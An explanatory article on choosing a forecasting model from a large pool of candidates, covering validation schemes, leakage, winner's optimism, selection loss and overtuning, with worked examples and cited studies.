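# Choosing a Forecasting Model from a Large Pool: How Many Candidates Before the Winner Is Luck

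## Choosing one forecaster from a pool, and three ways the choice can mislead

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken over time, such as daily sales, hourly electricity demand, or weekly hospital admissions. A forecasting model uses earlier values to predict later ones. Many kinds of model can do this, and nobody can tell in advance which will do best on a given series. Forecasters therefore train several, score each on a period of past data that wasn't used to train it, and keep the one with the best score. Statisticians call this model selection.

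Cheap computing has made the pools large. Each model's score comes from a limited stretch of history, so it reflects luck as well as quality, because a model may happen to suit the months used to score it. Luck raises the best score out of five a little, and can raise the best out of five thousand a lot. How much luck is too much depends on what the forecaster wants, because luck can cause several kinds of damage, most of which people call "overfitting".

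### A pool of fifty

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, assembled a fairly typical pool of 50 models from 11 families of machine-learning methods, including random forests, support vector regression, gradient boosting and small neural networks. A *learner* is a procedure that takes in data and returns a fitted model. Most learners have *hyperparameters*, which are settings the user fixes before training. For instance, a random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and the user chooses how many trees to grow and how many input variables to try at each split. Combining 250 or 500 trees with 5 or 10 variables gives four entries in the pool from one learner. A *candidate* is a learner trained with one fixed setting of its hyperparameters. The *pool size*, K, is the number of candidates the forecaster compares before choosing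 one.

Cerqueira and colleagues used the first 70% of each series to choose a forecaster and held back the last 30%. The first part is the *estimation data*, everything available when the choice is made. It is split into training data, used to fit the models, and *validation data*, used to score the candidates. The last 30% is the *test data*, which plays no role in training or choosing, though some authors call this held-back part the validation set. Under the rules in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), validation data, but not test data, may be used to choose the model and hyperparameters, and nobody may change the pipeline after looking at the test results.

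A *loss* is a number for how bad a forecast was, such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Write $f_k$ for candidate k, $x$ for the recent values that it takes as input and $y$ for the value that follows. Its true expected loss is the average over all the new cases that the same source could produce:

$$L_k = E[\,\ell(y, f_k(x))\,]$$

Nobody can observe this. What the forecaster has is the *validation score*, the average loss over the n observations in the validation data:

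$$V_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ell(y_t, f_k(x_t))$$

Lower is better for both. The winner, w, is the candidate with the lowest $V_k$, and the *oracle*, o, is the candidate with the lowest $L_k$. The choice is difficult because w and o may be different candidates.

After choosing, forecasters usually retrain the winner on all the estimation data, so its score describes a model trained on less data than the one they use. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2010) shows that this makes any single candidate's score slightly too pessimistic if the learner improves with more data. Picking the lowest of many scores has the opposite effect and tends to make the winner's score too optimistic.

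### Scoring candidates in time order

The simplest scheme is a single *holdout*, which trains each candidate on the first part of the estimation data, perhaps 70% of it, and scores it on the rest. Forecasters also call this fixed-origin evaluation, where the origin is the last value the model has when it forecasts. It is quick and hard to get wrong. But *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) points out that on a single series it yields only one forecast for each number of steps ahead. The errors may also reflect whatever was peculiar to the holdout period. For example, a shop that validates only on December may choose a candidate that forecasts well at Christmas but poorly the rest of the year.

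*Rolling-origin evaluation* repeats the exercise from several origins. For example, an analyst might divide the estimation data into ten consecutive blocks, train each candidate on block 1 and score it on block 2, then train it on blocks 1 and 2 and score it on block 3, continuing through block 10 and averaging the nine results. The method is also called prequential evaluation or time-series cross-validation. According to *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), it is widely regarded as best practice. The training window can grow with each round, or it can stay the same length and slide forward, dropping the oldest block, which suits a series whose behaviour drifts. *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* (2026) forecasts COVID-19 counts in Ontario using 12 growing training windows, each followed by a 12-week validation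 block, with no data preparation that draws on anything later than the start of that block.

The early rounds are the weak point because candidates are trained on very little data, which may favour those that need little. One of the ten schemes that Cerqueira and colleagues compared in 2021 discards the first 40% of the rounds. More broadly, the review *Forecasting* (2020) makes clear that every scheme that scores candidates only on later data underuses part of the series, which is a problem when the series is short.

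*Blocked cross-validation* uses more of the data. It also cuts the series into contiguous blocks, but each block in turn serves for validation while the candidate trains on all the others, including later ones. Every observation is therefore used for both training and scoring. Neighbouring observations mostly stay on the same side of the split, and a stricter version drops a few observations on either side of the validation block to leave a gap. The test is less realistic, however, because a candidate can be trained on 2020 and 2022 and then scored on 2021.

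### Why random splits are suspect

Outside forecasting, the usual method is K-fold cross-validation with shuffling (K here counts folds, not candidates). It assigns observations to folds at random and uses each fold once for validation. The method assumes that observations are independent, which they seldom are in a time series. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of weather at noon and at one o'clock, which is so similar that if shuffling puts one hour in training and the other in validation, the candidate is tested on nearly the same data it was trained on. A candidate that does little more than memorise nearby observations will then score well. Flexible candidates memorise more easily than rigid ones, so shuffling can distort the ranking as well as inflate the scores. Arlot and Celisse cite a proof that, for one class of smoothing methods, cross-validation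 on positively correlated data picks a curve that follows the noise too closely. The standard remedy is to keep training and validation observations at least some distance h apart in time, with h large enough for the dependence to die out.

A random split also lets a model train on the future of the points that it must predict. This can happen even without shuffling if the forecaster cuts the series into short windows of consecutive values, which many learners take as input, before splitting it. Some windows then straddle the boundary. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect with a small neural network on 1,462 daily temperatures. Under ten-fold cross-validation, the leak cut the apparent error by as much as 20.5%, from 2.89 to 2.30 degrees. With a single ordered split, the reduction usually stayed below 5%. The study covered one series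 and one network, so the same mechanism will produce different percentages elsewhere.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) is a larger study, of classification rather than forecasting. On datasets with genuine time stamps and real drift, random splits raised measured accuracy by an average of 0.023, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The effect was near zero on datasets without real temporal structure. Only 14 of the 129 datasets in that experiment had time stamps that Roth could verify, so the 0.023 average comes from few datasets.

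So random splits are a problem only in some cases. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, proved that ordinary K-fold is valid for models whose only inputs are past values of the series, provided the models' errors are uncorrelated. Uncorrelated errors mean that the model has already captured the dependence in the series, so none is left to leak between folds. A model too simple for its series has correlated errors, and its score comes out too low.

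Real series can also drift over time. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, tested 11 schemes for estimating a model's error on 62 real series and compared each estimate with the error on a later stretch. The cross-validation schemes tended to underestimate the error, and the schemes that respect time order tended to overestimate it. Half of the series were stationary, meaning that their mean, variance and dependence over time stayed constant. Random K-fold cross-validation gave the best estimates by average rank on those series but was among the worst schemes on the rest.

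All these findings concern how close a score comes to the true loss, not whether it leads to the right choice. In the 50-candidate comparison, selecting with random splits worked about as well as selecting with most of the ordered schemes.

### Optimism, selection loss and false success

*Optimism* is the amount by which the winner's validation score flatters it:

$$\text{optimism} = L_w - V_w$$

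McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, call the same quantity selection-induced bias, but reverse the signs because they use a score where higher is better. The definition applies only to the winner. Some studies instead report how often a scheme underestimates a candidate's loss, whether or not that candidate wins. That rate can look harmless even when the winner's estimated loss is far too low.

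*Selection loss*, or regret, is how much worse the chosen candidate truly is than the best one in the pool:

$$\text{selection loss} = L_w - L_o$$

Selection loss is never negative, and it is zero when the chosen candidate is the oracle or just as good. Many studies report it as a percentage of the oracle's loss. Experimenters cannot observe the oracle, so they substitute the candidate that did best on the test data. That candidate's result is partly luck, so the measured selection loss is, on average, somewhat larger than the real one.

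*False success* involves a forecast from outside the pool. A *reference forecast* is a simple rule that any serious model ought to beat, most often the last observed value carried forward. Call its true expected loss $L_0$ and its validation score $V_0$. The crudest way to declare success is to see whether the winner has the better score, and the declaration is false when no candidate is truly better than the reference:

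$$V_w < V_0 \quad\text{although}\quad L_k \ge L_0 \ \text{ for every } k$$

A formal test would replace the left-hand side with the test's result. The right-hand side describes a common situation. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus unpredictable noise. Hewamalage and colleagues stress that the last observed value is then the best forecast in theory, so any forecast that beats it does so purely by chance. Share prices and wind speeds are close to random walks. If the pool contains a candidate better than the reference but the forecaster picks one worse than the reference, the error is in the choice and counts as selection loss.

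Each of these can occur without the other two. In the invented cases below, the pool has three candidates, A, B and C, and the reference forecast has a true loss of 10. Its validation score is also 10, except in the last case, where bad luck raises it to 10.8.

| Case | True losses (A, B, C) | Validation scores (A, B, C) | Winner | Optimism | Selection loss | False success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
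| Equally good candidates | 9, 9, 9 | 9.3, 8.2, 9.1 | B | 0.8 | 0 | no |
| Biased score, right order | 8, 9, 9.5 | 6, 7, 7.5 | A | 2 | 0 | no |
| Accurate score, wrong choice | 8, 9, 9.5 | 9.2, 9, 9.6 | B | 0 | 1 | no |
| Best of a poor pool | 10.5, 11, 12 | 10.5, 11.2, 11.9 | A | 0 | 0 | yes |

With equally good candidates it does not matter which one wins. The forecaster loses nothing by the choice and still reports an error of 8.2 where 9 is the truth. (The three must make different mistakes for this to happen. Exact copies would all get the same score, and a choice among them would add no luck.)

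The biased score is off by 2 for every model, so it still ranks them correctly. Cerqueira and colleagues illustrate a similar case with four models and two ways of estimating their errors, where the more accurate estimates rank the models wrongly and the less accurate ones rank them correctly. In the next case in the table, B's score is exactly right, but B is the wrong choice because A had an unlucky validation period. This mistake is easy to miss, because checking B against new data will show nothing wrong, and A, which would reveal the mistake, has been discarded.

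In the poor pool, the forecaster chooses the best candidate and knows its true error, but wrongly compares that error with a reference score that is too high by chance. More often, false success occurs together with optimism, when the lowest of the candidates' many scores falls below the reference's by chance.

A short calculation shows why a shared error does no harm to the choice. Write $O_k = L_k - V_k$ for the amount by which the score flatters candidate k. Then

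$$L_w - L_o = (V_w - V_o) + (O_w - O_o) \le O_w - O_o$$

because the winner's score is by definition no higher than the oracle's. Selection loss can therefore never exceed the difference between the flattery that the winner received and the flattery that the oracle received. Whatever the two have in common cancels. Arlot and Celisse start from this inequality when they explain why choosing by an estimated loss can work at all, and it is also the reason why McLatchie and Vehtari can say that safe selection does not need an unbiased score. It needs scores whose errors do not vary much from one candidate to the next, or else an oracle so far ahead of the field that the errors cannot hide it.

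The separation also appears in real data. Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026), in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, trained ten neural-network designs on each of 11 collections of series and compared seven ways of scoring them. They measured loss as the mean absolute error divided by that of a simple seasonal rule. Ordinary splitting by time gave the most accurate estimates, off by 0.109 on average, but its selection loss was 0.034. A scheme that scored candidates on series absent from their training gave less accurate estimates, off by 0.140, but had a lower selection loss of 0.016.

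In that experiment, part of the test data came from series that no candidate had trained on, which favors a scheme that rewards transfer to new series. When Cerqueira and colleagues removed this feature, splitting by time came first both at estimating error and at choosing a forecaster. Eleven collections are too few to rank seven schemes confidently, but they are enough to show that a scheme can be the best at estimating error without being the best at choosing.

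### Overtuning

So far the pool has had no order. In practice a search has one: the forecaster, or a program, tries hyperparameter settings one after another and always holds on to the best so far. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call the setting with the best validation score up to step t the incumbent. Each new incumbent has a better score than the last, but its true loss may be worse. *Overtuning* is the true loss of the current incumbent minus the lowest true loss among all incumbents up to that point:

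$$\text{overtuning}_t = L_{w(t)} - \min_{s \le t} L_{w(s)}$$

where w(t) is the incumbent at step t. A positive value means that the search once held something better and let it go.

Suppose a search tries four candidates with true losses of 9, 8, 8.5 and 7.5 and validation scores of 9, 8.4, 8.1 and 8.6. The first, second and third candidates each become the incumbent in turn. The third remains the incumbent because the fourth has a worse validation score. The final true loss is therefore 8.5. Overtuning is 0.5, because the second candidate, an earlier incumbent, had a true loss of 8. Selection loss is 1.0, because it also counts the fourth candidate, which was never the incumbent. Optimism is 0.4, the third candidate's true loss minus its validation score.

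If the search instead tries the third candidate before the second, the winner, its optimism and its selection loss stay the same. But the candidate with a true loss of 8 never becomes the incumbent, so overtuning falls to zero. Unlike selection loss, overtuning therefore depends on the order in which the search tries the candidates. It can never exceed selection loss, because the past incumbents are only some of the candidates.

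Schneider and colleagues also use a relative version, which divides overtuning by the largest true improvement that any incumbent achieved over the first candidate. In the original order that improvement was 1, from 9 to 8, and the search lost half of it, for a relative value of 0.5. A relative value above 1 means that the forecaster would have done better to keep the first setting.

They note that a gap between validation score and true loss is necessary for overtuning but not sufficient. If every incumbent's score were exact, each new incumbent would be a real improvement. Overtuning can still occur when the final winner's score is exact. In the table's third case, a search tries A and then B, and moves from a true loss of 8 to one of 9. B's score is exact, but the search abandoned A because A's score overstated its loss.

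### What people ask about pool size

Optimism concerns whether you can report the winning score as the error to expect. Selection loss is about whether you picked the best model you had, and overtuning is about whether you should have stopped the search earlier. False success is the concern if you are asking whether a large pool has found anything at all, on a series where perhaps nothing beats the last observed value.

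Whether a larger pool gives you a worse forecaster depends on the winner's true loss, $L_w$. Selection loss can mislead on this question because the oracle's loss also changes with the pool. If a pool of ten has an oracle at 9.0 and a winner at 9.2, and a pool of a thousand has an oracle at 8.0 and a winner at 8.6, the larger pool gives you a better forecaster even though selection loss triples from 0.2 to 0.6.

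How many candidates are acceptable depends on which of these the person choosing wants to keep small. Choosing among a thousand equally good candidates causes no selection loss, but it can make the reported error useless.

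## How the best validation score improves by chance as the pool grows

Suppose two candidates are equally good, and each is independently as likely to score better than its true performance as worse. The winning score is worse than the winner's true performance only if both candidates score worse than theirs, which happens a quarter of the time. The lecture slides *Model selection* use this case to explain why the better of the two scores is optimistic 75% of the time. With ten such candidates, the figure is 99.9%.

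### The expected best of K equal candidates

To find the size of the flattery, suppose that all K candidates have the same true expected loss L, and that each validation score misses L by an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. This s is the standard error of a score. Write the scores as

$$V_k = L - s Z_k$$

where each $Z_k$ is a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The candidate with the lowest score is the one with the largest Z, so the winner's optimism is

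$$L - V_w = s \cdot \max(Z_1, \dots, Z_K)$$

A single Z falls below some value z with probability Φ(z), and all K of them do so with probability Φ(z)^K. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest Z, and averaging over that density gives its expected value, $m_K$:

$$m_K = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, K\, \Phi(z)^{K-1} \varphi(z)\, dz, \qquad E[\text{optimism}] = s\, m_K$$

Here φ is the normal density. The integral is a special case of the formula that *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives for any rank. For two candidates, the integral equals 1/√π, or about 0.56. Evaluating it for larger pools requires a computer. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the results up to K = 200 and simulates K = 10,000. The table compares the exact values with two approximations.

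| Pool size K | Expected optimism $m_K$, in standard errors | Upper bound √(2 ln K) | Blom's approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.55 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 3.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 3.84 |

Each candidate added to the pool raises the expected optimism of the best score by less than the one before. A new candidate changes the best score only if it beats all the earlier ones, and the Kth of K equal candidates does that with probability 1/K, which is 10% for the tenth and 0.1% for the thousandth. Later candidates that do take the lead also tend to win by less, because the tail of a normal distribution thins out faster further from the mean. Adding a second candidate therefore raises the expected optimism by 0.56 standard errors, a tenth by 0.05 and a hundredth by 0.004. Doubling the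 expected optimism of a pool of ten takes a pool of almost 600.

### A bound and an approximation

The bound √(2 ln K) has a short proof, which *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) sets out in an appendix. Write $X_k = sZ_k$ for the flattery in each score. For any positive number δ,

$$e^{\delta E[\max X_k]} \le E[e^{\delta \max X_k}] \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} E[e^{\delta X_k}] = K e^{\delta^2 s^2/2}$$

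The first step is Jensen's inequality, by which the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials. The second step holds because the largest of several positive terms cannot exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by δ gives

$$E[\max X_k] \le \frac{\ln K}{\delta} + \frac{\delta s^2}{2}$$

and the right-hand side is smallest when δ = √(2 ln K)/s, where it equals s√(2 ln K). Nothing in the proof requires the scores to be independent, so the bound also covers pools of similar candidates.

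It is a poor estimate, though. At K = 2 it is more than twice the true value, and at K = 10,000 it is still 11% too high. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) quotes the leading correction for large K, which is to subtract

$$\frac{\ln\ln K + \ln 4\pi - 2\gamma}{\sqrt{8 \ln K}}, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.577$$

For 50 candidates this brings 2.80 down to 2.31, much closer to the exact 2.25. Some papers use the bound as if it were the expected value. For example, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) considers a company that submits 50 identical versions of a chatbot to a public ranking where each rating has a standard error of 6.34 points. The paper puts the expected gain from keeping the best rating at 17.7 points, but the exact multiplier gives 14.3.

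Blom's approximation, from the 1950s, is far better and needs only the inverse of Φ:

$$m_K \approx \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{K-\alpha}{K-2\alpha+1}\right), \qquad \alpha = 0.375$$

By this formula, the best of K normal draws lies roughly at the level that one draw in K would exceed. McLatchie and Vehtari base their correction for optimism on the formula and cautiously set α to 0.5, which raises the value for 50 candidates from 2.24 to 2.33.

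### Fifty equal candidates over 100 periods

Suppose that a forecaster compares 50 candidates on 100 periods of validation data. Every candidate has a true mean squared error of 1.00, and its squared errors have a standard deviation of 1.41. (That is the standard deviation of squared errors when the errors themselves are normal with variance 1.) If the losses in different periods are independent, the standard error of each score is 1.41/√100 = 0.141. The expected score of the winner is then

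$$1.00 - 2.25 \times 0.141 = 0.68$$

The forecaster would report a squared error about a third lower than its true value, for a model no better than the other 49. The expected winning score is 0.78 with ten candidates and 0.54 with a thousand.

The winning score varies around these averages, but not by much. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for the standard deviation of the largest of K normal draws. For 50 candidates it is 0.46 standard errors, or about 0.07 here, so the best score would fall between roughly 0.62 and 0.75 two times out of three. As the pool grows, the average rises and the standard deviation shrinks, from 0.59 standard errors at K = 10 to 0.35 at K = 1,000, so a large pool of equally good candidates is almost certain to produce an impressive winning score.

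### Pools in which no candidate is better

A few experiments come close to these conditions. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) studies programs that rewrite a language model's instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores higher on a fixed set of questions. It reports how large the best apparent gain would typically be if no rewrite were truly better than the original, and compares this with s√(2 ln K). The estimates from the bound come out too high in all three settings. Replacing the bound with the exact multiplier $m_K$ removes nearly all of the discrepancy:

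| Candidates | Questions | s√(2 ln K), in points | s × $m_K$, in points | Median best gain when none is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 100 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 50 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, used gene measurements from 102 prostate tissue samples, about half of them cancerous, and shuffled the labels so that no method could do better than guessing. For each of 20 shuffles, they scored 124 variants of ten classification methods by cross-validation. The median error over all variants and shuffles was 52%, but the median error of the best variant in each shuffle was 41%.

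With 102 samples and a true error of 50%, a measured error rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so the best of 124 independent candidates would be expected to have an error of about 37%. The real pool's best error was higher, which makes sense when many candidates are near-copies. When Boulesteix and Strobl held the selection of genes fixed, the best of the 16 remaining variants already had an error of 46%, so 16 candidates were enough to produce 6 of the 11 points of improvement.

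Their colon cancer data gave a lower best error, 31%, but it is a less clear example of improvement by chance. Forty of the 62 samples were tumours, so a classifier that always answered "tumour" would be wrong only 35% of the time. Some variants may have favoured that answer and been truly better than the rest.

### When one candidate really is better

McLatchie and Vehtari varied the pool size and the strength of the one useful candidate. They generated 100 observations of an outcome and K − 1 random predictors, of which at most one had a real effect. The pool of K models contained a baseline with no predictor and one linear model for each predictor. They kept the total variance of the outcome at 1, so a true coefficient of 0.3 means that the predictor explains 9% of it. They scored each model by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from a model trained on all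 the others, and then on independent test data.

With two models, optimism was negligible at every strength of the true coefficient. With 100, the winning score was unreliable until the coefficient reached about 0.3, because below that level the best of the useless predictors could look as good as the useful one. Even at K = 100, choosing the wrong model barely reduced actual accuracy. That may not hold for every pool. These candidates were all small variations on one simple model, so a wrong choice could do little harm, whereas a pool of forecasting models can contain some very bad ones.

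A strong candidate removes the optimism because it makes the choice a foregone conclusion. If the same candidate would win whatever the luck of the validation period, choosing it favours no particular luck, and its score is as unbiased as if it had been the only entry. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to* *The Optimizer's Curse*, give figures for three options whose true values are spaced equally apart. (Their original paper had understated the bias at every spacing above zero.)

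| Gap between neighbours, in standard errors | Expected optimism, in standard errors | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

In a larger pool, a better candidate needs a larger advantage to win reliably. Suppose that one of the 50 candidates in the running example has a true loss of 0.80, the other 49 stay at 1.00, and all the scores still have a standard error of 0.141. The better candidate wins less than a quarter of the time despite its 20% advantage, because the best score among the other 49 averages 0.68. With a true loss of 0.40, it would win about 96% of the time.

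Most pools have no single leader, only a range of quality. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, treat that case by letting the true losses vary normally with standard deviation τ. Leaving out any error that all the scores share, the expected optimism is

$$\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}}\; m_K$$

When τ is zero, this is the earlier formula. Optimism is 29% lower when the candidates differ in quality as much as their scores differ by luck, and 68% lower when they differ in quality three times as much. Optimism is therefore greatest when all candidates are equally good, and a forecaster who assumes they are will usually overestimate it.

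Hu and Tang tested their model on language models that rewrite their own instructions, in nine settings and with 8 to 256 validation questions. They predicted what fraction of the winner's lead over its rivals would survive on new questions. The normal model's predictions were off by 0.064 on average. Replacing the normal distribution with the actual distribution of the rewrites' effects reduced the average error to 0.034. In settings where occasional disastrous rewrites gave the actual distribution a long tail, the normal model overestimated how much of the lead would survive.

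### Searches that build on earlier winners

In many searches, the forecaster makes a series of choices rather than one, each building on the last winner. In forward search, for example, the forecaster starts with no predictors and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the validation score. Once the useful predictors are in, each further step adds whichever useless predictor happens to improve the score most. These chance gains accumulate, so the score can keep improving while the true loss stays level or gets worse.

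McLatchie and Vehtari simulated this with 100 predictors, of which 15 mattered, and 20 steps of search. With 100 observations, the validation score overstated the model's accuracy so much that their correction could not remove all of the bias. With 400 observations, the bias was negligible. The search fits only 1,810 models, but the effective pool is larger because each round's candidates depend on which model won the previous round. A bound on the optimism has to cover every combination of predictors the search might have reached.

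However, the luck from successive rounds doesn't simply add up. Hu and Tang ran searches that drew four rewrites per round, scored them on the same questions every time, and kept the best if it beat the current version. After 11 to 20 rounds, the current version's score was inflated by 13.6 points with 16 questions and by 1.7 points with 256. But replacements made after an earlier success overstated their gains by less than if they had been chosen on fresh questions. With 16 questions, the overstatement was 5.2 points instead of 9.7. This is plausibly because a rewrite that doesn't share the current version's luck must beat an inflated score, which blocks some false improvements and perhaps some real ones. In forward search, each new candidate contains the current model's predictors and shares much of its luck, so this effect is weaker.

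### Noise that is dependent or not normal

The formula $s\,m_K$ assumes equal quality, independent scores and normal noise, but optimism does not require any of these. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves that if every score is unbiased, the winner's expected optimism cannot be negative. This follows from the earlier inequality for selection loss. The winner's score overstates its quality by at least as much as the oracle's score does, and the oracle's overstatement averages zero.

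Candidates in most real pools are not independent, so the formula usually overestimates the bias. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of automated model search, measured a bias of 0.27 accuracy points where √(2 ln K) gave 1.30. The gap arose partly because all the candidates were scored on the same test cases.

The shape of the noise matters more as the pool grows, because the best score tends to come from further out in the tail. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) proves an upper limit on the winner's bias without assuming normal noise. For K independent scores with equal standard error s, the limit is s√((K − 1)/2). That is 4.9 standard errors for 50 candidates, against 2.25 under normal noise, and 22 for a thousand, against 3.24. Only specially constructed noise reaches the limit, but the result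 shows that the slow growth in the table depends on thin tails.

Forecast losses usually have their long tail on the high side, which is harmless here because the winner is the model with the lowest score. A squared error, for example, can be enormous but never negative. Averaging over many periods brings the scores closer to a normal distribution, but some of the skew remains. In the running example, if the forecast errors are normal, the exact distribution of the scores puts the expected best of 50 at about 0.71, compared with 0.68 under the normal approximation, and the expected best of 1,000 at about 0.60, compared with 0.54.

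The difference is easier to see in a more skewed distribution. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* also simulates the log-normal distribution, whose values are exponentials of normal ones. The largest of 10,000 draws averages about 50, which is 22 standard deviations above the mean, while the smallest cannot fall below zero, which is less than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean.

Heavy tails still make s hard to estimate, because a validation period without a crisis gives a standard error that is too small. The long tail can also lie on the good side when the forecaster scores candidates by their improvement on a baseline. McLatchie and Vehtari found such differences slightly skewed in that direction, so they estimate the spread from only the better half of the pool. If the tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, no multiple of s describes the optimism. McLatchie and Vehtari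 test for this by fitting a curve to the most extreme scores, which requires at least ten candidates. When the test fails, they recommend slower methods that resample the data.

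## Similar candidates and dependent observations

The formula for expected optimism, s times $m_K$, treats the candidates and the validation periods as independent. Fifty settings of one learner make nearly the same mistakes, so luck separates their scores by less than the formula implies, and the formula overstates optimism. A hundred consecutive periods may hold far less information than a hundred independent ones, so each score contains more luck than a simple standard error implies. Using that standard error for s therefore understates optimism. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

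### Noise that all candidates share

As the inequality for selection loss showed, luck that the candidates share cancels in a comparison. To see how much this reduces optimism, suppose that all K candidates are equally good, that each score has standard error s, and that every pair of scores has the same correlation r. Then each candidate's luck splits into a shared part C and a part $E_k$ of its own, all independent standard normal variables:

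$$Z_k = \sqrt{r}\,C + \sqrt{1-r}\,E_k$$

The shared part adds the same amount to every score and averages zero, so it drops out of the expected maximum:

$$E[\text{optimism}] = s\,E[\max_k Z_k] = s\sqrt{1-r}\;m_K$$

In the running example of 50 equal candidates and 100 periods, the expected gain was 0.32 when scores were independent. With r = 0.95, it falls to 0.32 × √0.05, or about 0.07, so the expected winning score is 0.93 instead of 0.68.

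High correlation among the candidates removes most of the bias from choosing the winner, but it doesn't make 100 periods more informative about the expected error. A calm validation period still lowers every candidate's score, including the winner's, and the winner's score has a standard deviation of about 0.14 around its average.

Shared noise also makes the choice more reliable. In the previous section, a candidate with a 20% advantage over 49 others won less than a quarter of the time. If its score shared 95% of its noise variance with theirs, it would win almost every time, because the noise that differs between candidates would have a standard deviation of only 0.03. These benefits depend on scoring the candidates on the same periods. A candidate that needs a longer history, and so skips the first year of validation data, loses part of the benefit.

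In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) suggested that similarity between models was one reason why researchers had reused public test sets for years with little visible overfitting. They compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Two classifiers agree on a photograph if both get it right or both get it wrong. The average pair agreed on 85% of photographs, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Two classifiers with the same error rate p, whose errors have correlation r, disagree on a share 2p(1 − p)(1 − r) of photographs. At the average accuracy of 75.6%, 85% agreement therefore means a correlation of about 0.6, which would cut optimism by more than a third.

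Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models one could test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and still be 95% sure that every measured accuracy was within one percentage point of the truth. The standard guarantee allows about 257,000 models, and accounting for the models' similarity raises that about fourfold. In a second experiment, with an automated search over neural-network designs, 20 randomly picked designs agreed on 97.5% of cases. Unrelated classifiers with the same 96.8% accuracy would agree on about 94%, so the correlation is again about 0.6.

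### Zhang and Zhao's audit of a model search

In *Winning by Peeking* (August 2026), Guilin Zhang and Kai Zhao measured the bias directly by auditing their own program, Orcetra. It tries a fixed set of standard models, then searches at random over learners and hyperparameters until its time runs out. With a nominal limit of 60 seconds per dataset, Orcetra had the best result on 57.1% of 513 public datasets, compared with 21.6% for AutoGluon and 10.9% for FLAML, two established programs.

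The comparison had two main defects. Orcetra scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best score, while its competitors chose their models using training data and used the test data once. Orcetra also checked the elapsed time only between candidates, so it ran for a median of 120 seconds, compared with 62 for AutoGluon and 70 for FLAML.

Zhang and Zhao reran a random sample of the datasets. This time Orcetra chose on a separate validation split, retrained the winner and scored it once on the test data. An outside process enforced the deadline, and each program got an equal share of the machine's resources. On 104 of the datasets they also scored the same searches under different selection rules, which isolates the effect of the rule.

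| Comparison | Datasets | Orcetra wins | AutoGluon wins | FLAML wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 143 | 59.4% | 19.6% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| Corrected run | 143 | 34.3% | 27.3% | 28.0% | 10.5% |
| Same searches, choosing on test data | 104 | 37.5% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 8.7% |
| Same searches, choosing on validation data | 104 | 32.7% | 27.9% | 31.7% | 7.7% |
| Same, with the winner retrained on all training data | 104 | 40.4% | 21.2% | 29.8% | 8.7% |

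After the corrections, Orcetra's lead over either competitor was no longer statistically significant. Choosing on the test data accounted for 4.8 points of the fall in win rate, and Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the rest to unequal computing time. This breakdown is approximate because the corrected win rates have standard errors of a few points.

To measure how the bias grows with the pool, they took the first K candidates in each search and found the best test score among them. They then subtracted the test score of the candidate they would have chosen using the validation data. Across 58 classification datasets, the average difference was 0.11 accuracy points for 2 candidates, 0.13 for 10 and 0.27 for 80. The last figure is the least certain, because the median search included only 16 candidates and few reached 80.

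The previous section compared the measured 0.27 points with a bound of 1.30, which is s√(2 ln K) with K set to 40. Some of the gap arises because the two figures are defined differently. The bound concerns how far the best score exceeds the average quality of equally good candidates, while the measurement compares the best score with a candidate already chosen on validation data, which is usually better than average. The two selection rules gave the same test score on two thirds of the datasets where they were compared. Using the exact multiplier for 40 candidates instead of the bound would also lower the prediction to about 1.03. If shared noise explained all the rest, the correlation between scores would be about 0.93. Differences in quality explain part of it, so the true correlation is probably lower.

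A bias of 0.27 points is small, but it is larger than Orcetra's median lead over its better competitor on the classification datasets, which was 0.10 points in the original run.

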